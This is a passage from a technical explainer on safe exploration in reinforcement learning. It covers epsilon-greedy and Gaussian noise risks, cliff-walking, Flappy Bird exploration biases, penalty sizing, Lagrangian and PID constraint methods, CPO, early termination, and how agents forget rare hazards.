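The policy that maximizes this sum is a softmax with temperature α, applied to values that include future bonuses. With α = 0.01, an action worth 0.05 less than the best one is about 0.7 per cent as likely to be chosen. The values also account for the agent's future random moves, so they are higher in states where random moves do little harm.

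Some algorithms, including common versions of soft actor-critic, adjust α automatically to keep the entropy near a target. How often the agent takes an action then depends less on how bad the action is. With two actions, an entropy of 0.2 (in natural units) means the agent takes the less likely one about 5 per cent of the time, even if it is disastrous. The algorithms usually enforce the target as an average over states, so the agent can be careful near a hazard if it acts more randomly elsewhere.

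For continuous actions, such as the speed of a robot's joint, the usual method is to add *Gaussian noise* to the action μ(s) that the policy prefers:

$$a = \mu(s) + \sigma\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

If the action becomes unsafe at a distance m above the preferred value, the agent crosses that limit with probability 1 − Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 16 per cent for a margin of one standard deviation, 2.3 per cent for two and 0.13 per cent for three. With seven joints, each two standard deviations from its limit, at least one crosses its limit in 15 per cent of steps. A low Q-value beyond the limit reduces this rate only if training moves the preferred action away from the limit or shrinks σ.

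### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example shows how these small probabilities accumulate. An agent must cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each move earns a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start, but the episode continues. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, and a route one row higher takes 15.

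With ε = 0.1 and four actions, each step along the edge carries a 2.5 per cent chance of falling. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one fall is

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{10} \approx 22\%$$

Because the agent has to start again after each fall, it falls about 0.29 times per completed journey, so it loses 29 points on average to save two moves. One row higher, the agent falls only after two random downward moves in a row. If it tries to move away from the edge after the first one, the chance of falling is about one in 1,600 per step, or 0.6 per cent over ten steps.

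As on the lava grid, Q-learning leaves future random moves out of its estimates, so it still chooses the edge. Sarsa includes them, which adds about 2.5 points to the estimated penalty for each step along the edge, so it learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Sutton and Barto found that Q-learning performed worse than Sarsa during training, although it had learned the values of the optimal policy. Zhong's *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* found the same contrast and noted that Sarsa's safer route takes more steps.

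If ε gradually shrinks towards zero, both methods end up on the edge. Falls lose the agent about 250ε points per journey and the detour loses it two, so the edge becomes the better route for Sarsa when ε drops below about 0.8 per cent. At that point, the agent still falls on about one journey in 50. When Sarsa switches to the edge depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, it would avoid the edge until the risk of falling there was down to about one journey in 500.

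How fast ε shrinks also affects the total number of falls. A Q-learning agent that has already settled on the edge route would fall about 2,900 times in 10,000 episodes with ε fixed at 0.1. If ε is 0.1 divided by the episode number, the expected total is two or three, but by episode 100 the agent makes a random move only about once in 77 episodes. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if it keeps updating every state–action pair, and a schedule this fast may leave much of the grid untested.

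The same pattern appeared in Flappy Bird, a video game in which a bird falls unless the player makes it flap. The bird scores a point for each pair of pipes it flies between, and the game ends when it crashes. *FlapAI Bird* (Vu and Tran, 2020) reported that Q-learning agents flew very close to the pipes, while Sarsa agents stayed near the middle of the gap. Q-learning averaged 67 pipes with ε = 0 and 63 with ε = 0.1, while Sarsa's average rose from 88 to 117. The average for a version of Q-learning that processed each game backwards, so that it learned from the crash first, dropped from 209 to 159.

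The scores are weaker evidence than the flight paths. With ε = 0, Sarsa always takes the action that Q-learning assumes, so the two methods are nearly identical, yet their average scores still differed by 20 pipes. Sarsa's 29-pipe improvement is not much larger, and the standard deviations were about as large as the averages.

Chen, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flappy Bird*, noticed that a Q-learning agent seemed to take greater risks as training continued. Chen suggested adding random moves during training so that the agent would have to play safely to get a high return. Ordinary Q-learning would ignore those moves in its value estimates, as it does in the cliff-walking task. The idea could work if the training code sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one but recorded the intended action. Q-learning would then treat the random moves as part of the game and assign a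 lower value to flying close to a pipe.

### Why coin flips crash the bird

A uniform choice between two actions looks neutral, but in Flappy Bird it sends the bird upwards. Suppose that a flap sets the bird's upward speed to 9 pixels per frame and that gravity reduces this speed by 1 in every frame without a flap. If the agent flaps with probability p in each frame, an average of (1 − p)/p frames have passed since the last flap, so the average upward speed is

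$$9 - \frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Chance of a flap in each frame | Chance of ten frames without a flap | Average movement per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 8 pixels up |
| 0.2 | 10.7% | 5 pixels up |
| 0.1 | 34.9% | level |
| 0.05 | 59.9% | 10 pixels down |

If a Flappy Bird agent decides whether to flap by a coin flip in every frame, a bird starting in the middle of a 512-pixel screen reaches the top in about 32 frames, or roughly one second. It then hits the first pipe, so the agent learns little about flying through gaps. In Vu and Tran's tests, an agent that flapped at random half the time passed an average of 0.13 pipes per game and never more than two.

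The level rate depends on the game's physics. Alhasoun and Alneghiemish (2021), in *Probabilistic Programming Bots in Intuitive Physics Game Play*, put it at 0.072 for their version. Designers can estimate it for their own game by running a random agent at several flap rates and plotting the bird's height.

The notes to *Using Deep Q-Network to Learn How To Play Flappy Bird*, an open-source project, recommend starting ε at 0.1 instead of the usual 1, because a high ε makes the bird flap too much and stay at the top of the screen. If a coin flip decides each exploratory action, the agent makes a random flap in only 5 per cent of frames at ε = 0.1. The notes also describe filling the replay buffer with 10,000 uniformly random steps before training, which would mostly store the same climb to the top. The published code uses epsilon-greedy actions for that stage instead.

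Gorana changed the probabilities of the random actions. When both actions were equally likely, the bird always flew up and crashed. Gorana reports that flapping with probability 0.2 and doing nothing with probability 0.8 completely solved the problem, and after 600,000 frames of training the bird no longer hit the pipes. With the physics in the table, a bird flapping at this rate would still climb, but more slowly, so it would pass through more heights and speeds before crashing. The project page for *FlapAI Bird* lists a default flap probability of 0.1 for random actions and describes doing nothing as the safer action.

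Biased random actions probably save training time in this game, but none of these projects compared training with and without the bias while keeping everything else fixed. Gorana also used smaller images and a smaller network than the projects that inspired the work, which may account for some of the speed. Chen's agent learned to play well without either fix. It started with ε = 1, reduced it to 0.1 over 600,000 updates, and averaged 82.2 pipes on the hardest setting, compared with 17.6 for human players.

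Alhasoun and Alneghiemish made a more direct comparison, although they tested planning rather than exploration during training. Their program sampled sequences of actions, simulated each one and chose a next move that avoided crashes. With a uniform prior over flap rates, it averaged 8.9 points with 30 milliseconds per move and 18.5 with 40. With a network that produced likely flap rates from the last four frames, it averaged 50.0 points in 1.5 milliseconds per move. Each average covers only ten games. Unlike a single fixed probability, the network's flap rate rose when the next gap was above the bird and fell when a flap would cause a crash.

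Biasing random actions towards doing nothing also changes which mistakes the agent makes. With ε = 0.1 and random actions split evenly between flapping and doing nothing, the agent flaps by mistake in 5 per cent of the frames where its greedy action is to do nothing. If only a tenth of random actions are flaps, that rate falls to 1 per cent, but the agent fails to flap in 9 per cent of the frames where its greedy action is to flap, up from 5 per cent. This is usually better, because the agent can flap one frame later but cannot cancel a flap. Chen found that almost all of the trained agent's failures on the hardest setting came from flapping when it should have let the bird drop.

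Biasing exploration towards one action also works for other agents if that action is usually harmless, such as braking in a slow vehicle in an empty yard. The bias can be dangerous if the harmless action depends on the state. For example, a bird just above the ground needs to flap, so a bias towards doing nothing makes a crash more likely.

### Holding an action for several frames

Another way to change random behaviour is to let the agent choose less often. Gorana first let the bird act only once every three frames. This made its random flights much more varied, but the bird sometimes could not act when it needed to, so Gorana switched to biased probabilities.

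The effect depends on what happens in the frames between choices. Many game-playing agents repeat the chosen action until the next choice, which in Flappy Bird can mean flapping several times in a row and keeps the bird climbing. The code for *Using Deep Q-Network to Learn How To Play Flappy Bird* does nothing in any skipped frames. Under the physics in the table, choosing by coin flip every three frames makes the bird climb at an average of 6.5 pixels per frame if the agent repeats the action, and 5 if it does nothing between choices. If it does nothing between choices, a coin flip every six or seven frames would keep the bird roughly level.

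Repeating random actions also takes an agent farther. On an open grid, 100 random moves take it about ten cells from its starting point, because many of them cancel out. If it holds each random move for four steps, it ends up about 20 cells away after the same 100 steps. This makes it more likely to reach both distant goals and distant hazards. On the cliff grid, an agent one row above the edge falls if it makes two random downward moves in a row. If it holds every random move for two steps, one random downward choice is enough, and the risk rises from one in 1,600 steps to one in 40 choices.

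For robots and other systems with continuous actions, designers can get a similar effect by correlating the noise over time. In a simple version, each noise value keeps a fraction ρ of the previous one:

$$x_{t+1} = \rho\,x_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sigma\,\xi_t$$

Independent noise makes a joint shake around its intended path, while correlated noise pushes it in the same direction for a while. With a correlation of ρ = 0.9 between consecutive steps, the noise moves the joint about 4.4 times as far over a long run as independent noise with the same spread at each step.

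If a limit is two standard deviations away, the action crosses it in 2.3 per cent of steps with either independent or correlated noise. After a crossing, the chance of another on the next step is still 2.3 per cent with independent noise, but about 58 per cent with correlated noise at ρ = 0.9. Correlated noise therefore produces the same expected number of unsafe steps but groups them into fewer, longer violations, so a given episode is less likely to contain one. This makes correlated noise safer when any single crossing is serious, such as a force that breaks a part, but more dangerous when damage builds up over consecutive steps, as with an overheating motor. If the hazard is a place, such as the edge of a table, the greater distance travelled under correlated noise usually matters more.

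### What cautious exploration fails to learn

An agent that rarely enters a hazard also collects little data about it. On the lava grid, an agent using softmax with τ = 0.1 almost never steps down again once it has learned that doing so is worth −1. If the designer later replaces the lava with a bridge, the agent will probably never discover it. The agent can also stop trying a useful action that gave a bad result by chance the first time. An epsilon-greedy agent would correct these mistakes sooner, but only because it keeps retrying actions it has rated poorly, and it would step into real lava at the same rate.

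Cautious exploration also limits what the agent learns about real hazards. With ε = 0.1, the biased Flappy Bird agent makes a fifth as many unwanted flaps as one that chooses exploratory actions by coin flip, so it has fewer examples of the mistake that caused most of Chen's crashes. Neither epsilon-greedy nor softmax accounts for how often the agent has tried an action. Methods that estimate the agent's uncertainty can distinguish an action that has repeatedly proved dangerous from one that went badly on its first try, and they are especially useful when training starts from a policy known to be safe.

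Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, argue for taking more risks early in training when the agent doesn't know any safe actions. Their method, LSVI-AE, estimates both the value Q and the safety cost g of each action, where a positive g breaks the constraint. It then chooses the action that maximizes

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) - Z\,\max\big(\hat{g}(s,a),\,0\big)$$

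LSVI-AE makes its estimates of reward and danger optimistic, so an untried action looks more rewarding and less dangerous than the data suggest. The penalty weight Z starts at 1, increases after each violation, and has a minimum that rises with the number of episodes. The agent can therefore test doubtful actions with little penalty at first but faces a much larger one later. LSVI-AE also uses an update like Sarsa's, because the safety penalty may rule out the highest-valued action.

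Wei and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions about the environment, the total violation grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, a run of 10,000 episodes would have about ten times the total violation of a run of 100, and a tenth as much per episode. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can achieve slower growth in this setting. Earlier methods could keep the agent safe throughout training with high probability, but they needed to know a safe action for every state or a set of safe transitions in advance. Without that knowledge, the designer can use LSVI-AE to make violations rarer over time, but some are unavoidable, so it is unsuitable when a single violation would be catastrophic.

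## Writing the hazard into the training objective

Most designers start with a fixed penalty for violations, but they can instead set a limit on total violations and let the training algorithm adjust the penalty, or end the episode at the first violation. LSVI-AE raises its penalty as violations accumulate.

### How large a penalty needs to be

If the penalty is too small, entering the hazard can be the best policy. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the agent can reach an unsafe state in one step or the safe goal in two. Each ordinary step carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the best policy is to go there, because the episode ends sooner. Going to the goal is better only if the unsafe state's penalty is above 2. Small penalties also failed in a simulated power plant, where an agent had to follow demand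 while keeping two temperatures within limits. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), agents with fixed penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.2 heavily violated those limits.

Large penalties can discourage an untrained agent from moving because it fails so often. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, falling into lava carries a penalty of λ, and standing still earns nothing. If an untrained agent that sets off has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the goal and a 50 per cent chance of falling, its expected reward is 0.05 − 0.5λ, so standing still is better for any penalty above 0.1. A trained agent that reaches the goal 99 times in 100 and otherwise falls would still set off for any penalty below 99. A penalty of 10 therefore hardly affects the trained agent, but the untrained agent learns from it to stand still. Exploratory moves will sometimes get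 the untrained agent out of this trap, though learning takes longer.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues looked for the smallest penalty that is always sufficient. If rewards elsewhere lie between R_min and R_max, they propose giving the agent a reward just below

$$\bar R = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

when it enters an unsafe state. The diameter D is the longest time, on average, that any policy can take to end the episode, starting from any state and leaving out policies that might never end it. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as chance takes over.

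The formula covers the worst case, in which the agent earns the highest reward at every step towards the hazard and the lowest at every step towards the goal. The difference over a whole episode is at most (R_max − R_min)D, so a larger penalty outweighs it. The formula divides by C because outcomes are partly random. If the safer policy lowers the chance of a fall by only 10 percentage points, it avoids only a tenth of the penalty on average, so the penalty has to be ten times larger.

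Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that a penalty above this size makes the optimal policy as safe as the environment allows. Their converse claim, that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, does not hold for every task. On the five-by-five lava grid with a step penalty of 0.01, an episode can last 23 moves without revisiting a cell, so the formula gives a penalty of about 23. A penalty of 1 is enough there because the goal is close and worth reaching. The formula's penalty works for any rewards in the range, but it can be many times larger than a particular task needs.

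D and C depend on every possible policy, so the agent cannot easily measure them. The practical version of the method records the highest and lowest values the critic has predicted so far and uses their difference as the penalty. If predictions have ranged from −3 to 1, the penalty is 4. This estimate leaves out C, but in a random environment each accidental fall lowers the critic's predictions, which increases the penalty.

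Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested fixed penalties from 0 to 5 on a lava grid where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to falls into the lava and large ones slowed learning, while the estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In a simulated robot navigation task, the estimated penalty sharply reduced collisions, but the agent earned less reward. The method applies only to hazards that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad, so an agent may take a very long detour to avoid a tiny risk of breaking a vase.

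### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

A designer who knows how much harm is acceptable can set a cost budget d and leave the size of the penalty to the *Lagrangian method*. The method combines reward and cost in one expression,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

and looks for the policy that maximizes it when λ, the *multiplier*, takes the value that is worst for that policy. If the policy exceeds its budget, the bracket is positive, and a larger λ lowers the total without limit. If the policy stays within budget, the worst λ is zero and the total is simply the reward. The winning policy is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that respect the budget, which is the solution to the original constrained problem.

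The algorithm alternates between two small steps. It moves the policy's parameters in the direction ∇J_r − λ∇J_c, and then it adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K_I\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

Suppose the budget is 25, the latest episodes had an average cost of 60, the step size K_I is 0.01, and the multiplier is 1. The multiplier rises by 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35, to 1.35. In the next policy update, one unit of cost counts as much as 1.35 units of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violations, which rises when the agent is over budget and can fall when the agent is cautious.

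If the multiplier starts near zero, an untrained agent can learn the task before the penalty becomes large enough to stop it from acting, but it behaves unsafely at the start. In the power plant, the agent with learned multipliers at first followed demand closely and broke the temperature limits, then returned within them as the multipliers grew. It ended with fewer violations than any of the agents with fixed weights.

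### Why the correction comes late

The multiplier is a running total of past overspending, so it responds slowly. Suppose that learning from reward pushes the average cost up by 10 per update, and that each unit of the multiplier pushes it down by 10. The two balance when the multiplier is 1. Starting there with a cost of 60, and with the same budget and step size as before, training goes like this:

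| Policy updates | Multiplier | Cost | Cost with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 57 | 39 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 41 | 21 |
| 5 | 2.12 | 19 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 0 | 22 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 25 | 24 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 50 | 25 |

The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the budget of 25, even when the cost is already falling quickly. It peaks just as the cost crosses the budget, and the agent then becomes so cautious that the cost drops to zero. The multiplier then falls until the cost climbs back to 25, but by then the multiplier is too low to stop the next overshoot.

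Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this pattern from control engineering. A controller that responds only to accumulated error is an *integral* controller, and when badly tuned, its output lags a quarter cycle behind the error. They saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the environments they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around hazards. Existing proofs that the Lagrangian method converges do not rule this out, because they assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which means many policies can break the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

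A PID controller adds two terms, a *proportional* one and a *derivative* one. If e is the current excess J_c − d and I is the running total of e, kept at zero or above, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ K_P\,e + K_I\,I + K_D\,\max\big(0,\ J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}}\big)\Big)$$

The proportional term responds to the current excess and shrinks as soon as the cost falls. With K_P = 0.05 (last column of the table), the cost drops below the budget after three updates, never falls under 17, and settles at 25. The derivative term responds to rising cost, even within the budget. With K_D = 0.1, a rise from 10 to 18 adds 0.8 to the multiplier before any violation. The integral term is still necessary because only it can hold the multiplier above zero when the cost is exactly on budget.

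Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term damped most of the oscillation in their tests, and adding the derivative term removed the overshoot in a task where a simulated four-legged robot presses buttons. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes from one update to the next, and the agent earned less reward.

The right settings also depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designer makes every reward ten times larger, the multiplier must also grow tenfold to have the same effect. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. In the navigation task they show, learning was then nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

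PID control gives the designer more numbers to choose, as *CSPO* (2026) points out. The choice is harder with several budgets at once. In the tests in *LOCU* (2026), only a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001, kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits. The running total can also grow very large when the budget is tight and the first policies are unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces it with a weighted average of recent excesses, which cannot build up like this. However, the average returns to zero once the cost is on budget, and so does the penalty. With the settings from the table, the agent would have to stay about 17 over budget to keep the multiplier at 1.

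Oscillation is still a research problem in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID Lagrangian methods are special cases of this approach. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), oscillation gets worse when a neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each state.

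### Checking the budget before each update

Lagrangian methods correct the policy after it has overspent. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, or CPO, tries to predict the cost of each new policy before adopting it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from an exact formula for the change in discounted cost between an old policy π and a new one π′:

$$J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

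The cost advantage A_c is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s instead of following the old policy, and d^π′ describes how often the new policy visits each state. Measuring those visits would require running the new policy, so CPO uses the states that the old policy visited. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the resulting estimate has the correct value and gradient at the old policy. The estimate becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one.

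CPO therefore limits how far the policy can move. At each update, it solves

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) \le \delta$$

The last condition defines the *trust region*. It keeps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two policies choose their actions, below a small number δ. Achiam and colleagues proved that a policy chosen in this way satisfies

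$$J_c(\pi') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state.

This guarantee can be very weak. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140, so a budget of 25 gives a bound of 165. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing. Reducing the possible excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and the policy would then hardly change from one update to the next.

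Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never exceeds the budget, provided the first policy is within it. The update penalizes every change to the policy, and when γ is close to 1 the penalty is so large that the steps become too small to be useful. CPO gives up this exact guarantee to take larger steps.

Even the weaker guarantee assumes that the algorithm solves the update exactly. *TRC* (2023) explains that CPO replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. CPO also estimates all of these from a limited number of episodes. A policy with a predicted cost of 25 may turn out to cost 30 because the true cost curves upwards or because the sampled episodes had unusually low costs. An untrained policy may also start so far over the cost limit that no policy in the trust region meets the constraint, and the algorithm must first bring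 the cost down. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did at least as well as CPO in an earlier comparison on Safety Gym.

### Ending the episode at the first violation

Many simulators end an episode when a robot falls over. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this practice to constrained problems. The method keeps a running total b of the cost in each episode. While b is within the budget d, the agent receives its normal reward. Once b exceeds d, the agent receives a termination reward r_e and the episode ends. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with no separate constraint, so any standard algorithm can solve it.

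Sun and colleagues proved that, if r_e is low enough, the best policy in this early-terminated problem is also the best policy in the constrained one. A policy that never exceeds the budget receives the same return in both problems, while one that exceeds it receives only the reward collected before the violation plus r_e. A sufficiently negative r_e makes that total lower than the best safe return.

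The value of r_e matters during learning too, because step penalties can give the agent a reason to end the episode. In a maze with a penalty of 0.1 per step, Sun and colleagues set r_e to −10. In other tasks, they found that lower values made the agent more conservative, reducing both cost and reward.

The proof assumes a deterministic environment. With random outcomes, the two problems differ, because the cost budget limits the average cost across episodes while the termination rule limits the cost of each episode. If half of a policy's episodes have a cost of 10 and the other half have a cost of 40, the policy meets an average budget of 25, but the termination rule would cut the higher-cost half short.

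Ending episodes early also saves the agent from learning about states it should never enter. If S is the number of states and S_c the number of hazardous ones, Sun and colleagues show that the worst-case loss of reward during learning is smaller by a factor of at least

$$\frac{S}{S - S_c + 1}$$

With 100 states, 40 of them hazardous, the factor is 100/61, or about 1.6. On the lava grid, with one hazardous cell out of 25, the factor is 1. The result applies to deterministic problems with finitely many states, where an agent cannot leave the hazardous region once it enters. The formula leaves out the time saved by shorter episodes, which can be substantial.

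Restarting the agent whenever it touches a hazard wastes less time, but it does not always reduce harm. Without these restarts, a million steps make up 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and an average cost of 60 per episode gives a total of 60,000. If the agent restarts at each contact and initially touches a hazard after about 20 steps, a million steps at that rate contain 50,000 violations. Restarting helps more when staying in the hazard does further damage. With a physical robot, someone also has to return it to the start each time.

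### When the agent never gets far enough to learn

An agent whose episodes end when it reaches the lava sees little of what lies beyond it, just as an agent whose episodes end at random tends to stay near its starting point. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation. To address it, they added a recurrent network to TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. The network summarizes the agent's last few steps and passes the summary to the policy and the critic. The modified algorithm did much better than plain TD3 when every episode began in the centre of the map, the starting point from which the agent saw the fewest states.

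This agent succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs in an easy maze, compared with 4 for CPO and 3 for a Lagrangian method. In a hard maze, it succeeded in 8, compared with 0 for CPO and 1 for the Lagrangian method. The agent differs from both baselines in its learning algorithm as well as its termination rule, so these results do not show how much of the gain came from ending episodes early.

On tasks that allowed some cost, Sun and colleagues also tried the stricter rule of ending the episode at the first unit of cost. The official budget was 25 in one navigation task and 50 in another. Their agent had the best final combination of high reward and low cost. In the second task, the strict rule even beat a version that let the agent track its remaining budget. But the strict rule fails when the agent has to incur some cost to succeed. If a costly line surrounds the starting point and the budget allows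 one crossing, an agent that restarts at every crossing never learns what to do on the other side.

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) combined early termination with random starting points. It trained simulated characters to imitate recorded human movements, including backflips and kicks. An episode ended if certain parts of the body, such as the torso or head, touched the ground, and the character received no reward for the remaining time. Because the imitation rewards were positive at every step, this loss discouraged falling without an extra penalty. Each episode started at a random point in the recorded movement, so a character could practise landing a backflip before it had learned to take off.

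The termination rule made a large difference for difficult movements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the backflip scored 0.791 with early termination and 0.379 without it, with random starting points in both cases. A spinning kick scored 0.848 and 0.358, while the scores for walking were nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.974. Peng and colleagues turned the rule off when they tested the characters, so those trained without it did not lose points for episodes that ended early. Most of the scores come from a single training run.

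They explain that the rule changes the training data. An untrained character soon falls, and without early termination it spends most of its training struggling on the ground. The network then uses much of its capacity on those states, and some characters learned to lie down and mime the movement. But a character trained with the rule gets almost no practice at recovering from a fall, so Peng and colleagues trained separate policies for getting up and had them take over when needed.

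### Stops learned from demonstrations and from people

Designers do not have to write the termination rule by hand. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, learned one from an expert's demonstrations. They recorded which states the expert visited, without needing to know its actions, and ended the learner's episode whenever it left that set. A small set makes learning faster but may exclude states that the best policy needs. If h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s during an episode of H steps, and each step earns between 0 and 1, the best policy inside the set falls short of the expert by at most

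$$H \sum_{s\ \text{excluded}} h(s)$$

With 100 steps and excluded states whose probabilities add up to 0.02, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested this on a slippery frozen lake with holes. They excluded the half of the states that the expert visited least, which made Q-learning much faster with only a small loss in final performance. Ten demonstrations were enough to choose these states well. For a simulated running cheetah, they ended the episode when any measurement went outside the range seen in a good policy's runs. Without this rule, many agents flipped onto their backs and slid along the ground.

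The rule stops the agent in states that the expert rarely visits, which are not always the dangerous ones. If the expert walks right beside the lava, the cell next to the lava stays in the allowed set. The rule also forbids harmless shortcuts that the expert never used. Having a careful demonstrator matters more for safety than for learning speed.

A person watching the agent can also decide when to stop it, without ever stating the reason. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, modelled such an observer, for example a passenger who grows uneasy with a self-driving car. Each action adds a hidden cost, and at step h the observer ends the episode with probability

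$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_h - b)}}$$

where C_h is the total so far and b measures the observer's tolerance. With b = 6, the chance of a stop is about 0.25 per cent per step if the agent has done nothing wrong, 12 per cent at a total of 4, and 50 per cent at a total of 6. The agent sees only whether the episode continues. Every step without a stop is evidence that recent actions were acceptable, so the agent can estimate the hidden costs from many episodes.

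Their practical algorithm, TermPG, trains three networks to predict the costs, gives the policy the lowest of the three estimates, and discounts future rewards by the predicted chance that the observer will stop the episode. In a driving game where the hidden rule was to avoid coins, TermPG averaged a reward of 8.7. An ordinary policy gradient method averaged 5.3, or 5.9 with a fixed penalty for each stop. Tennenholtz and colleagues then simulated a human observer with a model trained on 512 stops by five people. TermPG scored 8.3 in this test, and the fixed-penalty method scored 7.4.

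Penalizing each stop in TermPG itself had mixed effects. In simplified Atari games, the penalty raised the score from 9.7 to 11.8 in Space Invaders and lowered it from 8.2 to 5.1 in Breakout. These scores all measure reward, not how often the agent did what the observer disliked. The simulated passenger in the driving game forgot mistakes after 30 of the agent's decisions. With such an observer, an agent could earn more reward by spacing out its mistakes as well as by making fewer of them.

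### Matching the method to the hazard

A fixed penalty is a reasonable choice when the agent trains in a simulator, the hazard ends the episode, and the designer can estimate the range of returns. The designer can start with a penalty somewhat larger than the difference between the best and worst safe returns, and increase it if the environment is very random. If the agent stops moving early in training, a penalty that starts small and grows is likely to work better than one that is large from the start.

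A cost budget suits harm that the designer can tolerate in a known amount, such as wear on a robot's joints. The Lagrangian method with a proportional term is easier to implement than CPO and should be the first to try. The designer can reduce early violations by starting the multiplier above zero. It also makes sense to set the algorithm's budget below the true limit, since the cost will fluctuate around that budget.

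Early termination suits hazards where the agent has nothing useful to learn, such as a fall it cannot recover from, as long as resets are easy and the route to the goal avoids the hazard. Varied starting points help the agent see the rest of the task.

Designers can combine these methods, but if episodes end at the first violation, as on the lava grid, no episode can have more than one violation. With a budget of 25 violations per episode, the Lagrangian multiplier then falls to zero even if every episode ends in a violation, so the designer needs a budget well below 1.

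All of these methods also rely on recent experience of the hazard, so a critic can underestimate its cost once violations become rare. Early termination is no better suited to catastrophes than penalties are, because the episode ends only after the agent has caused one.

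## Why agents return to hazards they have already met

An agent that has learned to avoid a hazard can forget it once the hazard becomes rare in its training data, and then return to it. Even a hazard the agent has met recently can look safe if the agent relies on a critic to estimate future cost, because its estimates tend to be too low.

### How a hazard drops out of the data

Suppose a deep Q-learning agent keeps its last million steps in a replay buffer and trains on 32 random ones at each update. While it explores the lava grid with ε = 0.1, about 0.4 per cent of its steps end in lava, so a batch contains a fall roughly every eight updates. As the policy improves and ε shrinks, falls become rarer. When they make up 0.01 per cent of the buffer, or 100 steps in a million, the number of updates between batches that contain one is about

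$$\frac{1}{32 \times 0.0001} \approx 312$$

Between falls, the network adjusts to about 10,000 safe steps. After a million safe steps in a row, the buffer contains no falls, so no update lowers the value of stepping into the lava.

The estimated value of stepping into the lava then starts to drift, because the network uses the same weights for many states. An update that raises the value of a safe move beside the lava also changes the value of the dangerous move, often in the same direction because the two inputs are similar. Once the dangerous move has the highest estimate, the agent takes it. The fall adds a new example to the replay buffer, the estimate drops, and the cycle repeats.

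A larger buffer only delays this. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that even if the agent keeps every step it has ever taken, states the policy no longer visits shrink to a negligible share of the training data. If an agent falls 100 times in its first million steps and never again, then by ten million steps a random batch of 32 would include a fall about once every 3,125 updates, and by a hundred million about once every 31,250.

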